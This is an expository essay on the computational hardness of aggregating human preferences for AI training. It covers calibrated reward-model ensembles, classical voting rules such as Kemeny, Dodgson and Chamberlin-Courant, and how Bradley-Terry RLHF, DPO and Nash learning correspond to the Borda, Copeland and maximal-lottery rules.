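Deciding whether some population could have produced a given table is the *membership problem* for the polytope. If the answer is yes, there is always a short proof. Carathéodory's theorem implies that every table in the polytope is a weighted average of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is 191 for twenty candidates, and anyone can check such a list by adding up the weights. Finding such a list is hard. Halpern and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every possible table unless P = NP, because such an algorithm could be used to solve feedback arc set, which is NP-hard.

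First, the algorithm would let us decide whether any given table is possible. We would run it for as long as it would need if the table were possible, then check whether it had returned a group of rankings whose weights add up to the table. If it had, the table is possible. Otherwise the table is impossible, because the algorithm would have succeeded on any possible one.

A membership test, in turn, makes it possible to optimise over the polytope. Suppose each entry of the table has a weight, and the task is to find the table in the polytope with the smallest weighted sum of entries. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that one can get extremely close to the minimising point of a convex region with a polynomial number of membership tests. Roughly speaking, the algorithm uses the results to locate the boundary and keeps discarding parts of the region where the minimising point cannot lie.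 The method requires knowing a ball that fits inside the region and another that contains it, and their sizes must not differ too much. Both balls can be centred on the table in which every pair is tied. To show that the inner ball is large enough, Halpern and colleagues use McGarvey's construction, in which two voters agree on one pair and cancel out on all the others.

A linear objective can encode any directed graph by adding up, for each arrow from a to b, the share of the population that ranks b above a. If everyone has the same ranking, the total is the number of arrows that ranking reverses. If people differ, the total is the average of this number over the population, which can't be lower than the number for the best single ranking. The lowest total in the polytope is therefore the size of the smallest feedback arc set. Because this is a whole number, rounding a close enough estimate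 gives it exactly.

The theorem holds even when there is only one prompt, the developer knows every share exactly, and a calibrated group of about m²/2 reward models is certain to exist. So the difficulty does not come from noisy or missing data.

Economists and mathematical psychologists study versions of this problem when they ask whether observed choices fit a *random utility model*, in which each choice comes from a consistent ranking drawn at random. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that deciding this is also NP-hard, using the same link to optimisation. *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (2024) studies the question as "matrix rationalizability".

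Cases of moderate size can often still be solved. Smeulders and colleagues start with a small pool of rankings and use linear programming to look for weights that reproduce the table. If there are none, they search for a ranking that would bring the pool closer to the table, add it and try again. This search is a form of the feedback arc set problem, so the method may take very long in the worst case. In tests with 20 candidates on an ordinary dual-core computer, the method took about six seconds on average to reject random tables, none of which any mix of rankings could reproduce. Tables mixed from 20 rankings took about half a minute, but tables mixed from only five took about 20 minutes, probably because they lie closer to the polytope's surface and fewer combinations of rankings can reproduce them.

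The problem also becomes easy if the candidates lie on a line and each person likes candidates less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. If j lies between i and k, everyone who prefers i to j also prefers i to k, so the share for i over j cannot exceed the share for i over k. Smeulders and colleagues prove that a table is possible under this restriction exactly when some order of the candidates meets this condition for every such i, j and k, and that a computer can check this in polynomial time. The essay example fails the condition because two of the nine annotators put the compromise b last.

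### Settling for a close match

Most developers don't need an exact match. Halpern and colleagues measure a group of reward models by its calibration error. For each pair of responses, they take the difference between the share of models and the share of annotators that prefer the first response, then square it and average over all pairs. A gap of 10 percentage points on every pair gives an error of 0.01. They prove that for any target error ε, some group of about 1/(4ε) reward models reaches it, so 25 are enough for an error of 0.01. This number does not depend on how many annotators, prompts or responses there are.

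The proof samples k annotators at random, as in an opinion poll, and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a fraction p of the population prefers a to b, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected error averaged over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one possible sample has an average error within that bound.

This proves that a small group exists, but a developer who knows only the shares cannot draw one, because the draw requires the chosen annotators' complete preferences. For a single prompt, the developer could ask 25 random annotators to rank all the responses. Doing the same for all prompts would require a reward model that predicts each of those 25 people's preferences.

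For a single prompt, it seems a developer could build a small group from the shares alone. The following argument for this is derived from known results and is not a theorem in the paper. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to approach a point in a convex region by adding one corner at a time. *Dynamic Data-Driven Estimation of Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2017) uses the algorithm to fit a distribution over rankings to consumers' choices, and *Logic-Logit* (2026) uses a version that adds one type of customer at a time and then recalculates all the weights.

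Start with any ranking. At step t, compute the gap on each pair between the annotators' share and the group's current share, and find the ranking that best fits these gaps. Add it with weight 2/(t + 2) and scale down the others to make room, as *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) does in a different ranking problem. The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe then gives

calibration error after t steps ≤ 4/(t + 2).

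Finding the best-fitting ranking at each step is again the feedback arc set problem. To use an approximate solver, one can turn each gap g into two opposite arrows between the candidates, with weights (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2. Some ranking reverses at most half of the total weight, so a solver that reverses at most 1 + δ times the minimum weight adds at most δ to the final calibration error. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy showed in 2007 that such a solver runs in polynomial time on graphs of this kind for any fixed δ > 0.

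A solver that only guarantees a ranking within a factor of 2 of the best would be useless here. As the gaps shrink, all the weights approach one half and every ranking has about the same objective value, so almost any ranking would meet that guarantee.

With δ = 0.0025, about 1,600 steps reduce the error to 0.005. By the polling argument, drawing 50 rankings at random from the result, in proportion to their weights, adds at most 0.005 on average. The developer gets 50 rankings with an expected error of at most 0.01, while the existence proof shows that 25 rankings can meet the same bound.

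This is consistent with the hardness theorem, which concerns exact matches. The solver's running time rises steeply as δ shrinks, so the method runs in polynomial time only for a fixed error. It also needs the shares for every pair of responses to the prompt, and the resulting rankings can't be used for a new prompt. A trained reward model can score new responses, but each step would then have to find the best-fitting reward model, and the solver is not guaranteed to do that.

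A group of reward models can match the population overall and still include one that almost nobody agrees with. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward model disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. They count a reward model as an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest rate any reward model could achieve plus a margin that shrinks as the calibration error shrinks. For any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. Removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))², and the developer can use the group's own predictions to identify which reward models to remove.

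This guarantee is weak for populations that disagree a lot. If even the best single reward model would contradict 25% of judgments, then with β = 3 the theorem allows up to half the weight to go to reward models that contradict more than 75% of judgments. With β = 4, the guarantee is trivial, because no reward model can contradict more than 100% of judgments.

### Training a group in practice

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train with a heuristic called forward stagewise additive modelling, which resembles the Frank-Wolfe loop. They train the first reward model on the share of annotators who chose each response. They then compute the remaining gap between the predicted and actual shares on each pair, train the next reward model on these gaps, readjust all the weights, and repeat. Each new model requires another training run, which is not guaranteed to find the best possible addition.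 Developers also commonly keep only the majority's choice, which discards the information needed for calibration.

They tested this on four datasets of 3,217 to 263,256 pairs, and trained eight reward models on each, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B. Human annotators supplied the votes in three datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR). In the largest, PersonalLLM, the votes on each pair came from ten reward models.

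The benchmark was a reward model that always picks the majority's choice, which is the best possible single model that gives a definite answer on every pair. On a pair that splits 75 to 25, its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625. On held-out prompts, groups of two to four reward models already had a lower error than this benchmark on all four datasets. The gains tapered off at around six models.

The benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. Two reward models that disagree about everything, with equal weights, would predict a 50–50 split on every pair. If the majority's share is p, their squared error exceeds the benchmark's by

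(p − ½)² − (1 − p)² = p − ¾.

This useless pair would therefore beat the benchmark on any dataset where the majority's share averages less than 75%, such as MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit TL;DR (84%) are better evidence that the groups learned where people disagree. A comparison with a single reward model that predicts shares, such as a Bradley-Terry model, would have been a harder test.

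Some of the measured error is unavoidable because, with only four annotators per pair, the observed share is a noisy estimate of the population's share. On a pair where the population is evenly split, this noise adds an average of 0.0625 to the error, even for a perfectly calibrated group.

The researchers tested whether the reward models had learned different preferences by having each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. The rankings clearly differed, though least among the models trained on Reddit summaries, but the top-ranked responses suggest that the differences were fairly mild. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models all ranked cautious, neutral answers first, and these varied mainly in tone, emphasis and length.

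### What pairwise shares leave open

Even a perfectly calibrated group may look quite unlike the population, because different populations can produce the same table. In the earlier example of two populations that tie on every pair, half the people in one population like *a* best, while nobody in the other does. More annotators or more computing power would not help tell them apart.

Therefore, no method that uses only pairwise shares can always choose each response as often as people rank it first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shares do set an upper limit on how many people rank a response first. Everyone who ranks a first also prefers a to each rival, so the fraction who rank a first cannot exceed a's lowest share against any rival. For the nine annotators, these limits are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. They sum to 1, as the true fractions must, so they are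 the true fractions. In the tied populations, each limit is one half, so a's true fraction could be anywhere from zero to one half.

Kim and colleagues propose choosing each response with a probability proportional to its limit. They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, where the limits averaged 19% and the true fractions necessarily averaged 5%. Every film still got at least 49% of the probability that its number of supporters would justify, whereas standard RLHF gave some films none. But the proportional method's choices won only 60% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, against 78% for RLHF. Kim and colleagues also prove that with M candidates, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every group of supporters more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is 10% for 20 candidates.

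Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn a population's average reward from anonymous preferences.

Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same shares. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that all produce a 50–50 split. The population may consist of two camps with firm, opposite views. Each annotator may waver and choose differently from one day to the next. Or everyone may find the responses equally good and pick one at random because the form requires a choice. A group of reward models calibrated to the split would treat all three situations as a lasting division, although only the first involves a lasting division.

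Better questions can separate these cases. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking annotators to rank several responses or pick the best one, which would provide information on first choices. Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting annotators say they have no preference, and asking some of them the same question twice. If two different annotators disagree about a pair 50% of the time, and one annotator asked twice gives different answers 10% of the time, the 40-point difference is due to lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two changes together identify the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people without a preference. So far they have tested this only on synthetic data.

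## Which other ways of combining judgments are hard to compute?

Kemeny rankings and exactly calibrated groups of reward models are hard to find because a fast method for either would also solve the feedback arc set problem. Many other rules are hard to compute too, including some that pick a single winner, choose a short list of principles or settle several connected questions. Most have a fast substitute, but it may give a different answer.

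### Turning a candidate into a majority winner

A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that beats every other candidate by majority. The nine annotators who ranked the essay responses have no such winner, because their majorities form a cycle. Three rules choose the candidate that needs the fewest changes to come first, but they count different changes. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876 to count swaps between adjacent candidates in the voters' rankings. Young proposed in 1977 to count the voters one would have to remove. Slater's rule counts the majority arrows one would have to reverse, whatever their weight.

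| Response | Dodgson: swaps | Young: annotators removed | Slater: arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Response a wins under the first two rules. Under Slater's rule all three responses tie, since reversing any one arrow breaks the cycle.

In larger elections, the swaps in Dodgson's rule interact. To pass the response at the top of someone's ranking, a candidate must first pass everything in between, including rivals it already beats. Finding the fewest swaps means choosing whose rankings to change and how far to lift the candidate in each. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that deciding whether a given candidate wins is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, as it is for Kemeny's rule.

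Often the search is unnecessary. For each rival the candidate doesn't beat, one can count the votes the candidate still needs and check whether at least that many voters rank the rival directly above the candidate. If this holds for every such rival, each needed vote takes one swap, and the total number of needed votes is the minimum number of swaps. For example, response a needs one more vote to beat c, and five annotators rank c directly above a. *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* proves that this method nearly always succeeds when the rankings are random and the voters far outnumber the candidates. The theorem doesn't cover real rankings, because they aren't random.

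Another option is to change Dodgson's rule slightly so that the winner is easier to compute. Under the original rule, copying every voter the same number of times can change the winner. Fishburn's variant prevents this by, in effect, allowing fractions of a swap, and Rothe and Spakowski show in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* that linear programming can find its winner in polynomial time. For the original rule, Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues give two fast algorithms in *On the Approximability of Dodgson and Young Elections* that overestimate the number of swaps by at most a factor proportional to log m for m candidates. According to Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues in *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log m.

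Young's rule requires searching over groups of voters to remove. Rothe and Spakowski proved that its winner question is also complete for Θ₂ᵖ, and the 2012 journal version of the approximation paper shows that approximating the number of removals within any factor is NP-hard. As with Dodgson's rule, a variant that allows fractions is easy to compute (*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*). Simpler ballots can also help. If annotators only approve or disapprove of each response, no majority prefers another response to the one with the most approvals, so that response wins with no removals if the rule accepts ties. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) shows that finding the number of removals for the other responses is still hard, and that the winner question is again Θ₂ᵖ-complete if the rule requires strict majorities.

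Slater's rule is Kemeny's rule with all margins set to one. Lampis proved that deciding whether a given response is a Slater winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, even with seven voters. Finding a Slater ranking is already NP-hard with three voters, because every majority in Peters's three-voter construction is two to one, which makes the Kemeny and Slater rankings the same. The problem is easier when some responses are near-copies. If all responses in a group have the same majority result against each response outside it, some optimal ranking keeps the group together, and each group can be ranked separately. For twenty responses in four such groups of five, one would check 4 × 120 orders within the groups and 24 orders of the groups, instead of 2.4 × 10^18 rankings.

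### Choosing a short list for a divided group

Developers who guide a model with written principles may have to pick a short list from a large pool. Suppose twelve annotators mark the principles they approve of, and the list has room for three. Seven annotators approve of three principles about accuracy (A1, A2 and A3), four approve only of a principle about brevity (B), and one approves only of a principle about formal language (C). If the list consists of the three principles with the most approvals, all three will be about accuracy, and the third of the annotators who support brevity will get no principle they approve of.

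The *Chamberlin-Courant rule* maximises the number of annotators who approve of at least one principle on the list. *Monroe's rule* assigns the same number of annotators to each principle, here four, and maximises the number who approve of the principle they are assigned to. *Proportional approval voting* (PAV) scores 1 for the first principle on the list that an annotator approves of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and maximises the total across all annotators.

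| List | Chamberlin-Courant | Monroe | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 7 | 7 | 12.8 |
| A1, A2, B | 11 | 11 | 14.5 |
| A1, B, C | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Chamberlin-Courant gives a third of the list to a single annotator, while Monroe's rule and PAV divide it roughly in proportion to group size.

Finding the winning list is NP-hard under all three rules. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar showed this for Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe's rule in 2008, and Aziz and colleagues showed it for PAV in 2015. If the list length is fixed, a computer can try every list in polynomial time, but a pool of 100 principles allows about 75 million lists of five and about 3 × 10^25 lists of thirty. If opinions lie along a single left-to-right line, Chamberlin-Courant can be computed in polynomial time, but the standard version of Monroe's rule remains NP-hard.

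For Chamberlin-Courant, a simple greedy method comes with a guarantee: keep adding the principle that brings in the most new annotators. Suppose the best list of k principles would represent OPT annotators, and the greedy list represents g so far. Adding the whole best list would bring in at least OPT − g more, so at least one of its k principles brings in (OPT − g)/k or more. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps

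annotators represented ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × OPT > (1 − 1/e) × OPT ≈ 0.63 × OPT.

For three principles, the guarantee is 70%. The greedy method falls short if we add a compromise principle that five accuracy supporters and three brevity supporters approve of. The method picks this principle first because it has eight approvals, and ends up representing eleven annotators, whereas A1, B and C represent all twelve. Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e for lists of every length. Even when some list would represent everyone, the greedy list may leave out more than a third of the annotators.

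A greedy version of Monroe's rule picks the principle that can represent the most annotators who approve of it, removes those annotators, and repeats. In the example, where each principle may represent up to four annotators, this finds the optimal list. Greedy PAV has the same 63% guarantee for its score, but it can leave a large united group with nothing, which exact PAV never does.

The *Method of Equal Shares*, which Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, gives a proportionality guarantee in polynomial time. Each of the n annotators gets a budget of 1, and each principle costs n/k, which is 4 in the example. A principle's supporters split its cost as evenly as their remaining budgets allow, and the method always buys the principle whose largest individual payment is lowest. It buys A1 first, because the seven accuracy supporters pay only 4/7 each. They then have 3 left between them,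 too little for A2. The four brevity supporters buy B for 1 each, and nobody can afford anything else.

One place on the list is still empty. A common remedy is to raise everyone's budget until the supporters can fill the list. With a budget of 8/7 each, the accuracy supporters have enough for both A1 and A2, and the final list is A1, A2 and B. In general, if a fraction ℓ/k of the annotators all approve of the same ℓ principles, at least one of those annotators approves of ℓ or more principles on the list. Exact PAV gives the same guarantee.

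Proportionality reduces total approval, here from 21 to 18, but it is unclear how large the reduction has to be. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) tested rules for dividing public money among projects and found that greedy rules written by a language model gave higher total satisfaction than variants of Equal Shares and were similarly fair.

All these rules also assume that people's support for a list follows from their support for its items. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants showed little preference between the individual principles of two kinds of constitution but preferred one kind when they saw the constitutions whole. A list also doesn't determine how a model will apply it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) greedily built lists of 30 principles from preference data.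 When a language model read a list, it chose the same response as a majority vote among the list's principles in only 73% of comparisons.

### When a language model writes the statements

A fixed pool of statements may lack the one that would best represent a group. In *generative social choice*, the candidates are all possible statements, which are too many to list. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with two kinds of query, which ask a language model either to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement or to write a new statement for a given group.

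With 100 people and five statements, the method first queries for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the list, removes the 20 people who like it most, and repeats with the rest, much like the greedy version of Monroe's rule. If the queries return perfect answers, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement represents 20 people, and no group of 20 or more can all rate another statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The older condition, justified representation, doesn't require each statement to represent the same number of people. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the older condition in a list of seven, which leaves the other five places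 unconstrained.

The method takes polynomial time if each query counts as one step, but answering the second query requires a difficult search for people who could agree on a statement. GPT-4o struggled with this search, so Fish and colleagues used clustering to find like-minded people and had the model write a statement for each cluster. They also proved that if a query can cover at most an eighth of the n participants, any method that guarantees representation needs at least (2/k) × e^(n/(12k)) queries in the worst case. For 10,000 participants and five statements, that is about 10^72. This bound would hold even if P = NP, because it concerns what the queries can reveal. But the bound depends on contrived populations. If opinions have enough structure, random samples are enough, and their size does not depend on the number of participants.

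In a pilot on abortion policy, the method produced five statements from the views of 100 US residents. In a second sample of 100, 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models are weak at capturing diverse preferences, especially on contested topics. The pilot is some evidence against this, since abortion is contested and people rated the final statements themselves. However, the model had long survey answers from each participant.

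*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to imperfect queries and to a limit on the total number of words. If predicted ratings can be off by β and written statements can fall short of the requested rating by δ, a group's loss can reach 2β + δ, and no method can guarantee less. On four datasets of drug reviews and city proposals, 5% to 19% of the sampled alternative statements exposed an under-represented group, compared with 13% to 68% for the baselines. The ratings came from GPT-4o rather than from the people concerned.

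The latest work, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), applies these ideas while a chatbot is answering a question. It starts from a pool of simulated individuals and chooses a few whose answers should represent the population. The method resembles Equal Shares. Supporters pool their budgets to buy an answer, and the standard for counting as a supporter gradually drops. This takes on the order of mn log n steps for n people and m answers. Checking whether a selection of k answers is proportional takes longer, since the algorithm the paper uses needs up to 2^k times as many steps.

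To save time, the system predicts the simulated answers and generates only the selected ones. In tests on political questions and personal advice, this method produced proportional selections more often than standard clustering or random choice, though its success rate fell as k rose from 3 to 10. These tests compared selections with the simulated answers, so they didn't measure how well the simulations match real people.

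Choosing an existing statement can work better than writing a new one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) measured how well single statements avoid objections from groups large enough to deserve a veto. Two rules that chose among 100 existing statements, one of them the Borda rule, slightly outperformed language models that could write their own.

### Answers that have to fit together

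Annotators may also answer several connected questions about one response. Suppose a response passes only if it is both accurate and safe:

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when each annotator is consistent, the majority's answers can contradict one another. This is the *doctrinal paradox*, which Kornhauser and Sager described in 1993 using an example in which three judges had to decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it.

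One solution is the *premise-based procedure*, which takes majority votes on accuracy and safety and derives the verdict from them. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, note that it runs in polynomial time but can overrule a unanimous verdict. For example, a response might fail if it is false, insulting or dangerous, and three annotators might each find a different one of these faults. All three would fail the response, but the procedure passes it because no single fault has a majority.

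The *distance-based procedure* instead chooses the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the annotators. In the table, each annotator's set has four disagreements with the others, and answering "no" to everything has five, so the three annotators' sets tie. Kemeny's rule does the same for questions that ask which of two candidates is better, where consistent answers form a ranking. Endriss and colleagues used this connection to prove that deciding whether some optimal set contains given answers is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof also shows how to write the problem as an integer program, which standard solvers can attempt. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) looks for restricted kinds of logical constraint that make such procedures easy.

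Testing in advance whether majority voting on a rubric's questions could ever produce a contradiction is harder still. This problem belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe lies above Θ₂ᵖ.

### Counting and searching

The easy rules add up counts, so a response's approvals or Borda score can be calculated without deciding where the other responses place. The hard rules require finding the best combination, such as a ranking, a group of voters to remove, a list of principles or a consistent set of answers, and the value of each part depends on the others. Under Chamberlin-Courant, for example, A2 adds seven annotators to the total if the list is empty, but none if A1 is already on it.

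Equal Shares also selects one list out of millions, but the list only has to be fair to large groups, and the method can find one by making one purchase at a time without revisiting earlier ones. Stronger fairness conditions can make the problem hard again. Boehmer and colleagues mention one such condition, local stability. For some sets of judgments, no list satisfies it, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

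| Rule | Complexity of the exact result | Polynomial-time substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Approval count, Borda, majority vote on each question | Polynomial | None needed |
| Kemeny | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Borda |
| Slater | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Copeland (number of majority wins) |
| Dodgson | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Fishburn's variant with fractional swaps |
| Young | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Variant with fractional removals |
| Chamberlin-Courant | NP-hard | Greedy method, at least 63% of the optimum |
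| Monroe | NP-hard | Greedy version |
| Proportional approval voting | NP-hard | Method of Equal Shares |
| Balanced representation over all possible statements | Polynomial with ideal queries, exponential if queries cover too few people | Queries on random samples, if opinions are structured |
| Distance-based judgment aggregation | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Premise-based procedure |

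## What does standard preference training compute instead?

The methods that developers commonly use to train models on preferences all belong with the easy rules. If every response can get its own score, independently of the others, each method either counts votes or solves a linear program. (Real reward models have a limited number of parameters, which tie the scores together and change some of these results.)

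Kemeny's rule and a Bradley-Terry fit can both be written as a search for the scores with the lowest total penalty across all judgments. For each judgment, let d be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other. Under Kemeny's rule, the penalty is 1 if d is negative and 0 if d is positive. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−d)), which is 1.31 when the scores contradict the judgment by one point and 0.31 when they match it by one point. The Bradley-Terry total is a convex function of the scores, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill approaches the lowest possible total. But replacing Kemeny's penalty with this smoother one can change which response ranks first.

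### An example where the rules disagree

A user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. Response a states the dose, b states the dose and adds a warning, and c gives no dose and refers the user to a pharmacist. Five annotators rank them, best first:

- three annotators: a, b, c
- two annotators: b, c, a

The majorities are 3–2 for a over b, 5–0 for b over c, and 3–2 for a over c. They contain no cycle, so the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. It contradicts four judgments, while b, a, c contradicts five.

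The Borda rule puts b first, with 7 points against 6 for a and 2 for c.

### Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose each pair gets the same number of comparisons, and let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means minimising

L(r) = − Σ p(x, y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over all ordered pairs.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for every response x:

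Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y), with both sums over all y other than x.

The right side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. Adding ½ to both sides, to count x compared with itself, turns the left side into f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y. The function f is the same for every x and always increases with t, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

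In the example, fixing c's score at 0 gives a about 1.24 and b about 1.55. These scores imply the following shares:

| Pair | Actual share for the first | Share implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |

The fit matches each response's average share (a's two shares add up to 120% in both columns), but it puts b ahead of a even though a wins their comparison, so it violates pairwise majority consistency. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda rule does satisfy Pareto optimality. If a and b start out equally likely, tuning with β = 5 turns b's lead of 0.3 points into odds of between four and five to one in favour of b. Direct preference optimization minimises the same loss with (1/β) × log(new probability / original probability) in place of r, so it favours the same responses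 if the probabilities are unrestricted.

In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Anderson and colleagues stated the general form of the link to the Borda rule in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

The outcome also depends on which responses the developer compares. If the developer draws both responses at random from the model's output, the theorem still holds, but a response's Borda score becomes its chance of beating a random draw. Response a does 10 percentage points better than b against a draw of a or b, but 40 points worse than b against a draw of c. So b scores higher exactly when c makes up more than a fifth of the model's output.

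### Majority labels give the Copeland rule

Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice on each pair. Each p(x, y) is then 1 or 0, and the sum on the right side of the equation is the number of rivals that x beats by majority. The same proof shows that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives both results from one lemma. In the example, a has two wins, b has one and c has none, so a comes first.

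This argument has a gap when a response beats all its rivals. Fitting that response would require every σ(r(x) − r(y)) to equal 1, which no finite scores achieve, so no best fit exists and the scores keep growing. A small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) × Σ r(x)², fixes this. The penalty adds λr(x) to the left side of the equation. That side still increases with r(x), so the scores still rank responses by number of wins.

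The Copeland rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but it ignores the size of each majority, so a 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote. It also ties the three essay responses that the nine annotators judged, because each has one pairwise win.

Some papers describe the standard method differently. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) compares training on a reward model to choosing a Copeland winner. But its formula adds up the margins rather than counting wins, which in general gives the Borda winner. The two rules agree in the paper's example because every comparison there is either unanimous or tied.

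### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Another family of methods doesn't give each response a single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. They then look for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against any other policy. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that this goal is the same as a voting rule from the 1960s called the *maximal lottery*, which picks a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

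One can think of it as a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins the majority margin of their response over the other, and the second player loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is an optimal way to randomise in this game. For a finite list of responses, it is the solution to a linear program:

maximise v, subject to Σ p(x) × margin(x over y) ≥ v for every response y,

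where the p(x) are probabilities that sum to 1. Twenty responses give 21 unknowns and 20 of these inequalities, which a computer solves almost instantly. The problem is easy because a lottery doesn't have to put the responses in order. A Kemeny ranking has to break every cycle somewhere, whereas a lottery can spread its probability around the cycle.

For the five annotators, the maximal lottery chooses a every time, because a beats both of the others. For the nine annotators, it chooses a with probability 5/9, b with 1/9 and c with 3/9. Since b loses to a by 3 and c beats a by 1, the lottery's expected margin against a is (−3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/9 = 0. Its expected margins against b and c are also zero.

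These probabilities don't match how the annotators are divided. More of them rank b first than c, yet the lottery gives c three times the probability of b. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution fits diverse preferences better than a single reward, using an example in which the majorities form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the solution must randomise when no response is majority-preferred. But when one response beats all the others, the lottery always selects it, even if it wins each contest by only 51 to 49.

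| Rule | Result for the five annotators | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit (Borda) | 6, 7 and 2 points for a, b and c | b |
| Fit to majority labels (Copeland) | 2, 1 and 0 wins | a |
| Kemeny | a, b, c, with four contradicted judgments | a |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | a with probability 1 | a |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the same preferences on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with three colours as the responses. They trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Standard RLHF almost always chose the Borda winner, and a self-play method almost always chose the majority's favourite. When preferences among the colours formed a symmetric cycle, self-play chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

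### Self-play on open-ended text

A linear program needs a list of all the responses, and nobody can list every possible text. Nash learning therefore relies on self-play. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the policy generates several responses, a preference model or an annotator compares them, and each response's reward is the share of the other responses it beats. One policy can play both sides because the game is symmetric.

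The rewards shift as the policy changes. With the nine annotators' preferences, when the policy mostly writes a, c gets the highest reward because it beats a. Once c is common, b gets the highest reward, and once b is common, a does again. The policy may keep circling the solution without settling on it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all its versions approaches a maximal lottery, but to use that average, a developer must either store many versions or train a new model to imitate them.

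Munos and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the original policy. They prove that the latest version then approaches the solution of the penalised game, with a KL divergence of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With τ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof treats the probability of each response as a separate number that training can adjust freely. Munos and colleagues also offer algorithms for neural networks inspired by the same idea, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

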